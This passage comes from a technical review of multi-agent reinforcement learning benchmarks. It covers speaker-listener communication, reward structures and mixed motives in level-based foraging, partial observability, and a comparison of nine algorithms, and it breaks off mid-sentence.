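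Lowe and colleagues suggest that the older methods failed mainly because of the "lack of a consistent gradient signal", meaning that the reward doesn't reliably push the policy in the right direction. If the speaker sends the right message but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalised for a good choice. More steps make this worse, because the reward then depends on more of the listener's moves. MADDPG's centralised critic can distinguish a bad message from a bad move.

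Two simpler versions of the task support this explanation. Older policy-gradient methods could learn when the listener only had to report, in a single step, what the speaker had seen. They could also learn when the agents and landmarks always started in the same, evenly spaced positions. The small number of messages therefore did not prevent learning. The methods failed when the agents had to work out a code while the listener was also learning to reach landmarks whose positions changed.

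MADDPG requires the other agent's policy during training, which may not always be available. In a variant of the method, each agent instead estimates the other's policy from its behaviour. This variant reached the same success rate without learning much more slowly, even though the speaker's estimate of the listener's policy was fairly inaccurate.

The older methods failed in the 2017 experiment after 25,000 episodes, or 625,000 steps if episodes lasted 25 steps, as in Farama's code. In the later benchmark, two independent learners, IA2C and IPPO, trained for 20 million steps and averaged −12.60 and −13.10, well above the −17 of a team that ignores its messages. The 2017 experiment therefore shows that a centralised critic helped agents learn a code quickly, but not that agents need such a critic to learn one.

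### Old messages in a replay buffer

In speaker-listener, stored experience goes out of date when the meaning of a message changes. Suppose the speaker first uses message A for red, and the replay buffer stores steps in which the listener receives A, goes to the red landmark and earns a good reward. If the speaker later switches to using A for blue, training on those old steps still teaches the listener that A means red.

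Ahilan and Dayan solve this by rewriting the old messages. The buffer also contains what the speaker saw at the time, in this case the colour red. Before the listener learns from a stored step, the program shows this colour to the current speaker and replaces the old message with the one the speaker would send now. The listener then learns what the current message for red means.

Rewriting a stored message works because it changes only what the listener observes. Everything else in the stored step, including the positions and the reward, stays valid for the listener's actual move. Rewriting a stored physical action would be much harder because the program would have to work out the resulting positions. The method requires access to the speaker's observations and policy, so it is a centralised training method.

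Ahilan and Dayan tested the correction on a harder version with five landmarks, using 20 training runs. Ordinary MADDPG levelled off at a reward that corresponds to reliably reaching only four of the five goals. MAAC, another algorithm with a centralised critic, had the same problem. The correction substantially improved both, and the listener reached all five goals more often. It also helped when a quarter of the messages were lost at random. They also tried a simpler remedy, which gave MADDPG's critic the current training iteration number so that it could distinguish old experience from new, but this did not help.

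Individual runs with the correction often jumped from four goals to five, while runs without it changed slowly. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the speaker occasionally finds a better message for the missing goal, and that the corrected listener can respond before the speaker gives it up. Their explanation fits the problem with shared messages described above, where a speaker that tries an unused message gets no benefit until the listener learns what it means.

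IQL, an independent learner with a replay buffer, averaged −18.36 in the benchmark, slightly worse than the local optimum. Stale messages may also have contributed to this result. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that close coordination is infeasible for such a learner because it learns from old experience in which the other agents behaved differently than they do now.

### Double speaker-listener

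In double speaker-listener, both agents move and speak. Papoudakis and colleagues use this version in their agent-modelling paper, where two agents and three landmarks start in random positions and each is red, green or blue. Each agent has to go to the landmark of its own colour. It can see the other agent's colour but not its own, so each agent depends on the other to tell it where to go.

At each step, an agent observes the other agent's colour, the message from the previous step, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agent. It then moves and sends a message.

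| | Speaker-listener | Double speaker-listener |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | The listener | Both agents |
| Who sends messages | The speaker | Both agents |
| Who knows the goal | The speaker knows the listener's goal | Each agent knows the other's goal |
| Size of a message | 3 | 5 |
| Reward at each step, the same for both agents | Minus the squared distance from the listener to the goal | Minus the average distance of the two agents from their own goals |

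Scores on the two tasks are not comparable because one reward uses squared distance and the other uses plain distance. The calculation of 4/9 per step therefore applies to only one of them.

A pair now needs two codes, one for each direction, and these don't have to match. If each message is one of five symbols, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 perfect codes in each direction, or 3,600 combinations. The agents can also see each other, so messages are no longer the only possible way to communicate. An agent could in principle lead its partner to the right landmark, as agents did in Mordatch and Abbeel's world, but it would usually have to move away from its own goal to do so.

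Farama's library has a similar two-way task called simple_reference. According to *Multi-Agent Particle Environment MPE*, a repost of OpenAI's task descriptions, each agent has a target landmark that only the other agent knows, and the two share a reward.

Some researchers use the name "double speaker-listener" for the one-way task. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* reports results under this name, but its appendix describes ordinary speaker-listener, in which the speaker sees only the goal's colour and chooses from three messages, the listener chooses from five moves, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the listener and the goal. A reader can tell which task a paper used by checking whether both agents move.

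## Who is paid for what, and when foraging is mixed-motive

The two agents in speaker-listener receive the same reward at every step, so their interests never conflict. Foraging agents receive separate rewards by default, and each agent's reward depends on who else helped to load the food. This can put their interests in conflict, depending on settings that a task's name may not show.

### Dense and sparse rewards

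Rewards are dense if agents often receive non-zero ones, and sparse if they rarely do. Papoudakis and colleagues class speaker-listener as dense and foraging as sparse. In speaker-listener, the agents receive a penalty at almost every one of the 25 steps. A foraging episode with three foods has a reward on at most three steps, even if it lasts 50. Rewards are even sparser in the same researchers' warehouse game, where robots fetch shelves in 500-step episodes and earn a reward only when they deliver a requested one.

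A dense reward can guide an agent before it has succeeded. A listener that moves closer to the goal gets a smaller penalty at the next step, so it can learn which way to go. A foraging agent gets no reward for moving closer to food. It has to complete a load before it gets any reward to learn from, and the learning algorithm then has to determine which earlier steps made the load possible.

Frequent rewards help the speaker less, because they don't depend on its messages until the listener starts to respond to them.

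The two games also give agents different reasons to hurry. In speaker-listener, each time step the listener spends away from the goal adds to the penalty. In the open-source version of foraging, agents receive no direct penalty for waiting, so their only reasons to hurry are the step limit, discounting and the risk that another agent takes the food. With a discount factor of 0.99, food collected after 10 steps is worth about 90% of its full reward, and after 40 steps about 67%.

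### The foraging formula

When one or more agents load a food, each agent i that took part earns

rᵢ = (F × Lᵢ) / (T × S)

Here F is the level of the food, Lᵢ is the agent's level, T is the sum of the levels of all foods in the episode, and S is the sum of the loaders' levels. Agents that did not help load the food earn nothing. Papoudakis and colleagues give this formula in their guide to the environment, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the reward as equal to the level of the collected food, which fits the original 2013 rules better.

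The formula can be written as the product of F/T, the food's value to the team, and Lᵢ/S, the agent's share of that value. The loaders' shares add up to 1, so the team earns F/T whoever loads the food. The team's undiscounted return is therefore the fraction of the total food level that it collects, which is 1 if it collects all the food.

An agent that loads a food alone gets the whole F/T, regardless of its level. A higher level still helps, because the agent can load more foods alone and takes a larger share when it loads with others.

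The formula also limits how much an agent can gain from teamwork. The loaders' levels must add up to at least the food's level, so F/S is never more than 1, and an agent can never earn more than Lᵢ/T from one load. It earns this maximum whenever the loaders' levels add up to exactly the food's level, including when it loads a food of its own level alone. A level-2 agent therefore earns the same from loading a level-2 food alone as from loading a level-3 food with a level-1 agent. An agent can earn more from a food it needs help to load only if the foods it could load alone are below its own level.

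### A worked example

In a variant of the earlier short episode, agents A (level 1) and B (level 2) have three foods, of levels 1, 2 and 3, for a total food level of 6.

| Food | Who loads it | B earns | A earns | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A alone | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Level 1 | B alone | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Level 1 | Both | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Level 2 | B alone | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
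| Level 2 | Both | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Level 3 | Both | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

For the level-2 food, B earns (2 × 2) / (6 × 2) = 0.333 alone, but only (2 × 2) / (6 × 3) = 0.222 if A joins in. B can collect the food without help, so A's 0.111 comes entirely out of B's reward.

If the agents collect everything, B does best by loading the two lighter foods alone and the heavy one with A. B's return is then 0.833 and A's is 0.167. A does best by loading the level-1 food alone and joining B for the other two, which gives A 0.444 and B 0.556. The team's return is 1 in both cases, so a paper that reports only the team's return doesn't show how the agents divided it.

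If the agents were certain to collect everything and didn't discount later rewards, their returns would always add up to 1, so A could gain only at B's expense and the game would be competitive by the definition used so far. They have a common interest only because they may fail to collect everything, or may take too long.

### What the conflict can cost the team

Competition over shares reduces the team's return only if it delays the agents and discounting makes the later rewards worth less, or if the agents run out of steps and leave food behind.

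A delay often reduces the team's return by much less than the amount at stake between the agents. Suppose A could load the level-1 food now, but follows B to the level-2 food first and comes back six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the value of the level-1 food by about 6%, so the team loses about 0.01. A gains up to 0.111 by joining B, as long as B doesn't get back to the level-1 food first. A therefore has good reason to follow B, even though the team would do slightly better if they split up.

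The agents can lose much more by leaving food behind. The level-3 food is worth half of the team's return, and neither agent can load it alone. If they spend so long competing for the lower-level foods that they run out of time to load it, they lose 0.5 between them.

### A test for mixed motives

One way to test whether a task is mixed-motive is to compare how the agents rank its possible outcomes. The task is mixed-motive if they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, so their interests conflict, but both prefer the same outcome in some other pair, so they can also gain together. If the agents always agree on which outcome is better, their interests don't conflict, even if one receives more reward than the other.

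Foraging with the default rewards passes this test. B would rather load the level-2 food alone and A would rather join in, but both would rather collect the level-3 food together than leave it behind. Papoudakis and colleagues describe the conflict similarly, saying that agents have to switch between cooperating on items they can't lift alone and competing for items they can.

Speaker-listener fails the test because its agents share one reward.

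### Is foraging a social dilemma?

"Social dilemma" is a narrower term than "mixed-motive". It usually means that each agent has a reason to act selfishly, but all of them are worse off if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates.

The prisoner's dilemma, shown earlier, is the standard example. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had 186 visitors to a public science exhibition play it repeatedly, with the same payoffs, against computer programs. They point out that mutual cooperation gives the highest sum of payoffs (6) and the highest product (9), which they use as a measure of fairness.

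A contest over one light food looks similar at first. Suppose A and B are both standing next to the level-1 food. These are their rewards for the next step, with B's first:

| | A loads | A does not load |
|---|---|---|
| **B loads** | 0.111, 0.056 | 0.167, 0 |
| **B does not load** | 0, 0.167 | 0, 0 |

Each agent earns more by loading, whatever the other does, just as each player earns more by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. But if both agents load, they collect the food immediately and divide its full value between them. No other outcome is better for both, so acting selfishly does no harm and the contest is not a social dilemma.

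Foraging can produce a true prisoner's dilemma when time is short. Suppose both agents have level 3, and there is a large food (level 3) and a small food (level 1). Either agent can load either food alone. Both are equally far from the large food, one of them (chosen at random in each episode) is closer to the small food, and each has time for only one load. Compare two policies:

- **Divide:** the agent closer to the small food takes it, and the other takes the large one.
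- **Grab:** the agent always goes for the large food.

The food levels add up to 4, so the large food is worth 0.75 and the small one 0.25. If both agents divide, the team collects everything and each agent averages 0.5. If both grab, they load the large food together, get 0.375 each and leave the small food behind.

If one divides and the other grabs, the result depends on who is closer to the small food. In half of the episodes the divider takes the small food and gets 0.25, while the grabber gets 0.75. In the other half both go to the large food and get 0.375 each. The average returns are as follows, with the row agent's first:

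| | Divide | Grab |
|---|---|---|
| **Divide** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.313, 0.563 |
| **Grab** | 0.563, 0.313 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma because each agent does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both grab than if both divide.

The dilemma almost disappears if the agents have plenty of time. After loading the large food together, they can go on to the small one. If this takes five extra steps and the discount factor is 0.99, two grabbers average 0.494 each, versus 0.5 for two dividers. An agent can still gain a lot by grabbing when the other divides, but when both grab, they lose only about 1%, or nothing if there is no discounting.

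Foraging with individual rewards is generally mixed-motive, but it is a social dilemma only in some situations. Positions and levels are random, so a single task can include episodes with a dilemma, episodes in which the agents only compete for shares, and episodes in which they can collect separate foods without interfering with each other. The step limit affects how often a dilemma occurs.

### Settings that change the motives

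Under the original 2013 rules, each agent that loads a food receives the food's full level as its reward. B gets 2 from a level-2 food whether or not A helps, and A also gets 2 if it helps, so B has no reason to keep A away.

A's help never reduces B's reward for a load, but some conflict remains over timing. If B loads the food immediately, A gets nothing from it. If B waits ten steps for A to arrive, B loses 0.1 in step penalties and A gains 2. Their combined reward would be much higher if B waited, but B has no reason of its own to do so. The original game is therefore still mixed-motive.

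The open-source program has an option with a similar effect. It skips the division by T × S, so each loader earns the food's level multiplied by its own level. B then earns 4 from the level-2 food with or without A's help.

**Shared rewards.** Giving each agent the sum of all agents' rewards removes the conflict. Both agents get 0.333 when the team collects the level-2 food, no matter who loads it, so A has reason to help B only if that saves time or if B can't lift a food item alone. The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues gives all agents identical rewards, so its seven foraging tasks are cooperative.

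**Forced cooperation** prevents agents from collecting food alone, but it doesn't make their rewards equal. With agents A and B, every food has level 3. If there are two foods, each load gives B 0.333 and A 0.167, so B ends up with twice as much as A.

The agents nevertheless have no conflict. Both have to take part in every load, so B always gets two thirds of the team's reward and A always gets one third. Either can earn more only if the team collects more food or collects it sooner. Both agents therefore rank all outcomes in the same order, although the task is not strictly cooperative because their rewards differ. The same is true with three agents if all of them have to take part in every load.

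With more agents, the conflict can return. In the earlier example of four agents with levels 1, 1, 1 and 3, every food has level 3. The strongest agent earns 3/T if it loads a food alone but only 1.5/T if all four load it, so it does better when the others stay away. Papoudakis and colleagues advise using forced cooperation with no more than four agents, which still allows this case if each food's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels.

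### Reward rules in recent papers

Recent papers use the name "level-based foraging" for tasks with different reward structures. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses two foraging tasks of its own in which agents need to cooperate only some of the time. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) replaces the food with apples, oranges and plums, and rewards each agent only for the kinds that match its goals. The table compares these tasks with three from earlier sections.

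| Paper | Setting | Rewards | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (2025) | 10×10 grid; each agent sees a 5×5 area; agents need to cooperate for some foods | Shared; positive for eating food | Cooperative |
| *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) | Three agents must load one food together; 15 steps on a 7×7 grid or 20 on a 9×9 grid | Shared; 0.33 the first time each agent reaches the food, and 1 for loading it | Cooperative |
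| *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Forced cooperation; two agents and two foods on an 8×8 grid, or six agents and four foods on an 11×11 grid | One reward for the whole team | Cooperative |
| *NestRL* (2026) | Two agents must load one of three foods together; 8×8 grid; at most 80 steps | Shared; 10 for the first food, which ends the episode, and −0.1 at every step | Cooperative |
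| Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2026) | Two agents, both of level 1; three kinds of fruit | Individual; each agent earns a reward only for fruit it wants, and fruit that needs two agents pays more | Mixed-motive, though the conflict depends on what each agent wants |

Four of the five papers give all agents the same reward, so their tasks can be difficult but don't test how agents handle a conflict of interest. This is also true of the six-agent task in *LLM-Guided Communication*, where a few strong agents may be able to load a food without the others but gain nothing by excluding them.

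The papers also use different scales, so similar returns can mean different things. With the standard formula, a team return of 1 means that the agents collected all the food. In *Multi-agent In-context Coordination*, a team whose three members all reach the food but never load it gets 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.99, even though loading the food together is the joint action the task was meant to test.

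In *NestRL*, a team that never collects anything loses 0.1 at each of the 80 steps and ends with a return of −8. A team that succeeds ends with between 2 and just under 10, with higher returns for finishing sooner. A positive return therefore always means success.

*NestRL* uses three simple programmed partners, each of which goes only for its own type of food. All three types are worth 10 points to both agents, so a partner would get the same reward if it switched to another type. Its interests don't conflict with the other agent's, even though its behavior makes it look that way. The task therefore tests whether an agent can adjust to its partner's habits.

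In the version by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, the agents' preferences are part of their rewards. If both want apples, the situation is mixed-motive, because they may compete for a level-1 apple, which either can collect alone, but both gain from collecting a level-2 apple together. If one wants only apples and the other only plums, they don't compete for fruit, but neither has a direct reason to help the other.

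The researchers count a goal as worthwhile for an agent if the agent is rewarded for it and can either achieve it alone or expect help from a teammate with the same goal. They look for three kinds of mistake: going after fruit that gives the agent no reward, trying for fruit that requires cooperation when the partner doesn't share that goal (as an agent that always cooperates would), and missing a chance to cooperate (as an agent that always works alone would).

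Two agents with different tastes could still benefit from trading help. Suppose a level-2 fruit is worth 1 to the agent that wants it, and an agent that helps with the other's fruit loses 0.1 because of the delay. Both get 0.9 if they help each other and 0 if neither helps. But an agent that accepts help and gives none gets 1, while the one that helped loses 0.1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, even though the agents never want the same fruit. The definition of a worthwhile goal leaves out such trades, so an agent that waits for a partner to return a favour counts as making a mistake.

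## What each environment hides

Foraging with limited sight and speaker-listener are both partially observable, but they differ in how an agent can find out what it doesn't know.

| Task | What an agent doesn't know | How it can find out | What its policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging with full sight | What the others will do next | By watching them | Inference about partners, or a routine the team has settled on |
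| Foraging with limited sight | Also where food and partners are | By walking | Exploration and memory |
| Speaker-listener | The goal (listener only) | From the speaker's messages | A shared code |
| Double speaker-listener | Its own colour | From the partner's messages, with help from the partner's reactions | A code in each direction and, with an unfamiliar partner, inference about which code the partner uses |

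### Intentions

A foraging agent with full sight observes every position and level, so only the other agents' intentions are hidden from it. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses this version of foraging.

Agents that have trained together may not need to infer each other's intentions. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and earn reward for predicting the others' choices. Agents with memory averaged 9.97. Agents that received no observations still averaged 8.94 or 9.23, depending on the type of network, because the team had settled on simple, predictable routines. When two of the four agents were replaced with fixed policies, every type of agent fell below 5. A foraging team could rely on routines in the same way, so a high score with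 full sight doesn't show that its agents can infer a partner's intentions from its movements.

An opponent's intentions can matter more when sight is limited. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied a competitive foraging game without levels, in which food goes to whoever reaches it first. The agents start with a map of the food and the opponent, so the main unknown is where the opponent is heading. On a map with scattered food, agents given a module that predicts the opponent's next destination collected at least 95% of an even share when training succeeded, while agents without it collected 77–88%.

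On the same map, blanking out the prediction after training did less damage when the agents could see further, perhaps because they could react to the opponent directly. On a map with densely packed food, much of the module's benefit remained after the prediction was blanked out, because the module helped mainly by making training more stable.

### Places

In level-based foraging, an agent with limited sight has to search for food and remember what it has found. Food that is out of sight and food that has been collected look the same in its observation. If the agent leaves food it can't collect alone to look for help, it needs memory to know that the food was there, and even then it can't know whether it is still there.

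The agent may also have to keep track of its position. If coordinates start from the bottom-left square of the visible area, as Papoudakis and colleagues describe, an agent with a sight radius of 2 usually appears at (2, 2) in its observation, wherever it is on the grid, so it has to remember its moves to return to a food. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* instead describes the coordinates as absolute, which would make remembering moves unnecessary.

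*Forager* (2026) shows that a narrow view can change an agent's behaviour. In this single-agent game, mushrooms grow back after the agent collects them. With a wide view, a DQN agent mostly collected common mushrooms but crossed to another area when the more valuable ones had regrown there. With a view of size 7, it rarely crossed, because it could no longer see the regrowth and hadn't learned to go and check.

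In the level-based foraging experiments on agent modelling by Papoudakis and colleagues, the controlled agent sees four cells in each direction, or at most 81 of the grid's 400 cells, while its partner sees the whole grid. The direction the partner walks can therefore indicate where food is.

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* trains each agent to use its own observation to reconstruct what its teammates see. The method filters out details that the agent can't predict or that don't help it earn reward. But in the foraging tasks used to test the method's components, this inference failed completely without an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. A better estimate of where food is does little to help agents that have never found and loaded it together.

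### The goal

In speaker-listener, exploring doesn't help the listener identify the goal, because the landmarks look the same to it whichever one is the goal. But the reward gives the distance to the goal, and the listener knows its distance from every landmark, so a single reward would usually be enough to identify the goal. The task therefore tests communication only if the listener's policy doesn't receive the reward as an input.

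In principle, the listener doesn't need memory either, because the speaker sends a message at every step. Ahilan and Dayan therefore used agents without memory, noting that the current observation usually contains everything relevant in such tasks. But memory can make a large difference in practice. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained MAPPO teams with and without memory under matched conditions. Memory raised the return by 14.84 in speaker-listener and by 6.50 in simple_reference, the two-way version.

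In the Edinburgh benchmark, a speaker-listener team that ignores its messages scores about six points below a nearly perfect one. The gain in speaker-listener is more than twice that gap. Either the scores are on different scales, or the teams without memory also had trouble moving to the right place.

Memory may help by making a weak code more useful, though this is a conjecture. In the earlier example of a code just starting to form, a listener that uses one message guesses the goal correctly 43% of the time. If the speaker picks each message independently, a listener that remembers ten messages and goes by the most common one would be right nearly 60% of the time. Both agents would then have a stronger incentive to improve the code.

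A weak code is useful only in some tasks. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if there is a single best way to act without communication, a listener should completely ignore messages that are almost random. In speaker-listener, a weak code can still help, because the listener can wait slightly closer to the more likely goal.

The same paper introduces a game with messages in which one agent can see a treasure but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels. Pairs often settled on a partial solution where the first agent reported on a single tunnel and the second searched the rest. In speaker-listener, the listener can't make up for a poor code by searching.

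### An agent's own colour

In double speaker-listener, an agent may not know which colours an unfamiliar partner's messages stand for.

The partner's reactions can help the agent choose between possible codes, though they don't depend on the agent's own colour. Suppose some of the partners the agent trained with take a certain symbol to mean "blue". If the agent sends that symbol and its current partner heads for the blue landmark, the partner is probably one of them, and the agent can interpret its messages accordingly. To use these reactions, the agent has to remember what it sent and what the partner did next.

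### What a centralised critic adds

During training, a centralised critic can predict the expected return more accurately than a critic that sees only one agent's observations, which makes it easier to tell whether an action was good.

In speaker-listener, a centralised critic should help the speaker most. The speaker sees only a colour, but the return depends heavily on how far the listener starts from the goal. A centralised critic can account for that distance, whereas a critic given only the speaker's observation may rate a good message poorly because the listener started far away. In the Edinburgh benchmark, MAA2C scored about two points higher than IA2C, which is almost identical except that it lacks a centralised critic. MAA2C was also much more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.38 compared with ±3.62 for IA2C.

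In foraging with limited sight, a centralised critic can combine what all the agents see. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025) explain in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly build the critic's view of the game by joining the agents' observations. Any food that no agent can see is then hidden from the critic too. With full sight, each agent's own critic already has all the information about positions and levels.

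In double speaker-listener, a centralised critic receives both colours as input, so its value estimates can reflect whether each agent is heading for the right landmark. The agents still need messages to find their landmarks.

### Full sight against a two-cell view

The Edinburgh benchmark, first published in 2020, includes two pairs of foraging tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in how far the agents can see. The table shows the highest average return that each algorithm reached during training, where 1.00 means the agents collected all the food.

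| Algorithm | Two agents, forced cooperation, 8×8: full sight | Same task: two cells | Three agents, 10×10: full sight | Same task: two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| IA2C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IPPO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| MADDPG | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| COMA | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| MAA2C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MAPPO | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
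| VDN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| QMIX | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

On the two-agent task, five algorithms still collected everything with a two-cell view, so that view provides enough information to solve the task. The lower scores of IPPO and MAPPO must therefore come from how they learned.

One possible reason is that Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings on a foraging task where agents could see the whole grid. Their software offers networks with and without memory, and memory is less useful in that task. The chosen settings may have been poorly suited to tasks where agents have limited sight.

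A centralised critic made only a small difference when agents had limited sight. MAPPO scored 0.07 higher than IPPO on the two-agent task and 0.02 higher on the three-agent task, where MAA2C also scored 0.02 higher than IA2C.

Some algorithms did better when the agents' sight was limited. MADDPG improved on both tasks by more than the confidence intervals can explain. The gains for VDN and QMIX on the three-agent task are less certain because their confidence intervals with full sight were ±0.08.

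### Why seeing less might help

A narrower view makes the input less varied. On an 8×8 grid with full sight, a food item can be in any of 64 positions. With a radius of 2, it is either in one of 25 visible positions or out of sight. The input stays the same length, because objects out of sight still take up a triplet of values.

Coordinates may also be easier to use with limited sight. If they are measured from the corner of the visible area, food just east of the agent nearly always has the same coordinates, so the agent can learn one response to it. With full sight, the agent has to compare its own position with the food's. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that switching to a full view also changes the coordinate system in MiniGrid, another set of grid games. Comparisons like these don't isolate the effect of seeing more. Both explanations for the benchmark results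 are conjectures, and the one about coordinates fails if the coordinates are absolute.

Liao and colleagues tested the effect of sight more directly by training QMIX with four agents on a 10×10 grid, with five runs per setting. A sight radius of 10 covers the whole grid, while a radius of 6 covers about 77% of it, averaged over all agent positions. The last column shows their own method, which varies the radius during training.

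| Task | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Varying radius, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foods | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.005 | 0.993 ± 0.004 |
| Two foods, forced cooperation | 0.972 ± 0.037 | 0.769 ± 0.384 | 0.925 ± 0.064 |
| Four foods, forced cooperation | 0.277 ± 0.194 | 0.338 ± 0.339 | 0.798 ± 0.050 |

The narrower view's large advantage on the second task may be due to a single failed run. If the spread is a standard deviation, four runs at 0.96 and one at zero would give the average of 0.769 and the spread of 0.384. On the hardest task, the narrower view did slightly worse.

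The varying radius works as follows. Before each episode, the program picks the radius d with the highest value of

X(d) + 2√(log min(e, 5000) / N(d))

Here e is the episode number, X(d) is the average return with radius d over the last 5,000 episodes, and N(d) is how often the program used d in that period. The second term favours radii that the program has rarely tried. In foraging, the program usually started with small radii and moved to larger ones.

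Liao and colleagues also compared fixed radii of 2, 4 and 6. After two million steps, agents with a radius of 2 were ahead and those with a radius of 6 were last. By the end of training, the radius-2 agents had levelled off and the other two groups had overtaken them. A narrow view can therefore speed up early learning but limit the final result.

This may help explain the Edinburgh results. MADDPG, VDN and QMIX trained for only two million steps, so the benchmark may have measured them while a narrow view was still an advantage. But IQL trained for just as long, and its score on the three-agent task fell.

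Liao and colleagues say their method succeeds because irrelevant information is harmful. On the hardest task, however, a fixed radius of 6 did no better than one of 10, and the varying radius did far better than both. The gain there probably comes from starting with a narrow view and widening it.

Results from StarCraft suggest that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives win rates for SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark that randomises the units. In one scenario, QMIX won 62% of its games, and 65% when given the full state. A method that shares all the agents' observations won only 18%. The paper's own method, in which a language model designs the messages before training, won 68%.

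### Changing the message channel

A communication channel lets foraging agents learn about distant places without walking there. *LLM-Guided Communication* tests this with a sight radius of 1 and forced cooperation. Agents with the designed messages performed almost as well as agents that received the full state. Whether agents have to walk around to find hidden food therefore depends on the settings as well as the game.

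Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did much worse without any messages, but teams can learn to cope with an unreliable channel. When Ahilan and Dayan randomly dropped a quarter of the messages, teams trained with dropped messages did better than teams trained on a reliable channel.

Losing a quarter of the messages need not be a serious problem in this task, because the speaker keeps repeating itself. The chance of losing the first three messages is 1.6%. A listener with memory could act on the last message that arrived. Ahilan and Dayan's listeners had no memory, but they could see their own velocity, so a listener already moving towards a landmark can keep going when a message is missing.

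The effect of channel size is harder to judge from existing results. In the 2026 study by Tessera and colleagues, agents had three possible messages in speaker-listener and ten in simple_reference, and memory mattered less in simple_reference. The researchers link this to the richer channel, which makes information about the goal available at every step. But in simple_reference both agents move and send messages, so the two tasks differ in more than channel size. Widening only the channel in speaker-listener would be a cleaner test.

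Other research on unreliable channels offers remedies that could apply here. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes one method that drops messages at random during training and another that stores earlier messages in case later ones don't arrive. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) uses a game in which a speaker describes an image with a sequence of symbols, and noise hides some of the symbols without the speaker knowing. The speaker can protect its message by repeating information within it. In speaker-listener, a message is a single symbol, so the speaker can only repeat it at later steps, and the delay adds to the penalty.

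## Teams trained together on both environments

Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on both games under one set of rules, so their results can show whether a method that does well on one also does well on the other. They always scored teams that had trained together, so the results measure how well each algorithm trains a team, not how well its agents cope with new partners.

### The nine-algorithm comparison

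The benchmark has 25 cooperative tasks: six matrix games, four particle games (including speaker-listener), five StarCraft battles, seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues trained each algorithm on each task with five different random seeds. In foraging and the particle games, they trained the five on-policy algorithms (those without a replay buffer) for 20 million steps and the four off-policy algorithms (those with one) for two million. They consider this fair because a buffer lets an algorithm learn more from each step.

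Each team played 100 test episodes at each of 41 evenly spaced points during training. The main results give the average over the five runs at the best of these points. This makes algorithms whose scores fluctuate look slightly better than they are.

The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings once per environment, on a single task, using three runs for each combination of settings. They used speaker-listener for the particle games. For foraging they used 15x15-3p-5f, which has three agents, five foods, full sight and no forced cooperation. These are the best two tasks to compare, because every algorithm used settings chosen for them. But if an algorithm barely learns and every combination scores around 0.1, the choice between combinations is mostly noise, and that choice also determines the algorithm's settings for the other foraging tasks.

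| Algorithm | Training steps | Speaker-listener | Rank | Foraging (15x15-3p-5f) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 20 million | −10.68 ± 0.30 | 1 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 3= |
| MAA2C | 20 million | −10.71 ± 0.38 | 2 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 2 |
| QMIX | 2 million | −11.56 ± 0.53 | 3 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 8 |
| IA2C | 20 million | −12.60 ± 3.62 | 4 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 1 |
| IPPO | 20 million | −13.10 ± 3.50 | 5 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 3= |
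| MADDPG | 2 million | −13.56 ± 1.73 | 6 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 7 |
| VDN | 2 million | −15.95 ± 2.48 | 7 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 6 |
| IQL | 2 million | −18.36 ± 4.67 | 8 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 5 |
| COMA | 20 million | −30.40 ± 5.18 | 9 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 9 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. IA2C's interval on speaker-listener is wide enough to suggest that one of its five runs failed. With so few runs, its score is not significantly different from MAPPO's.

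### How far the two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. If d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms, the table gives

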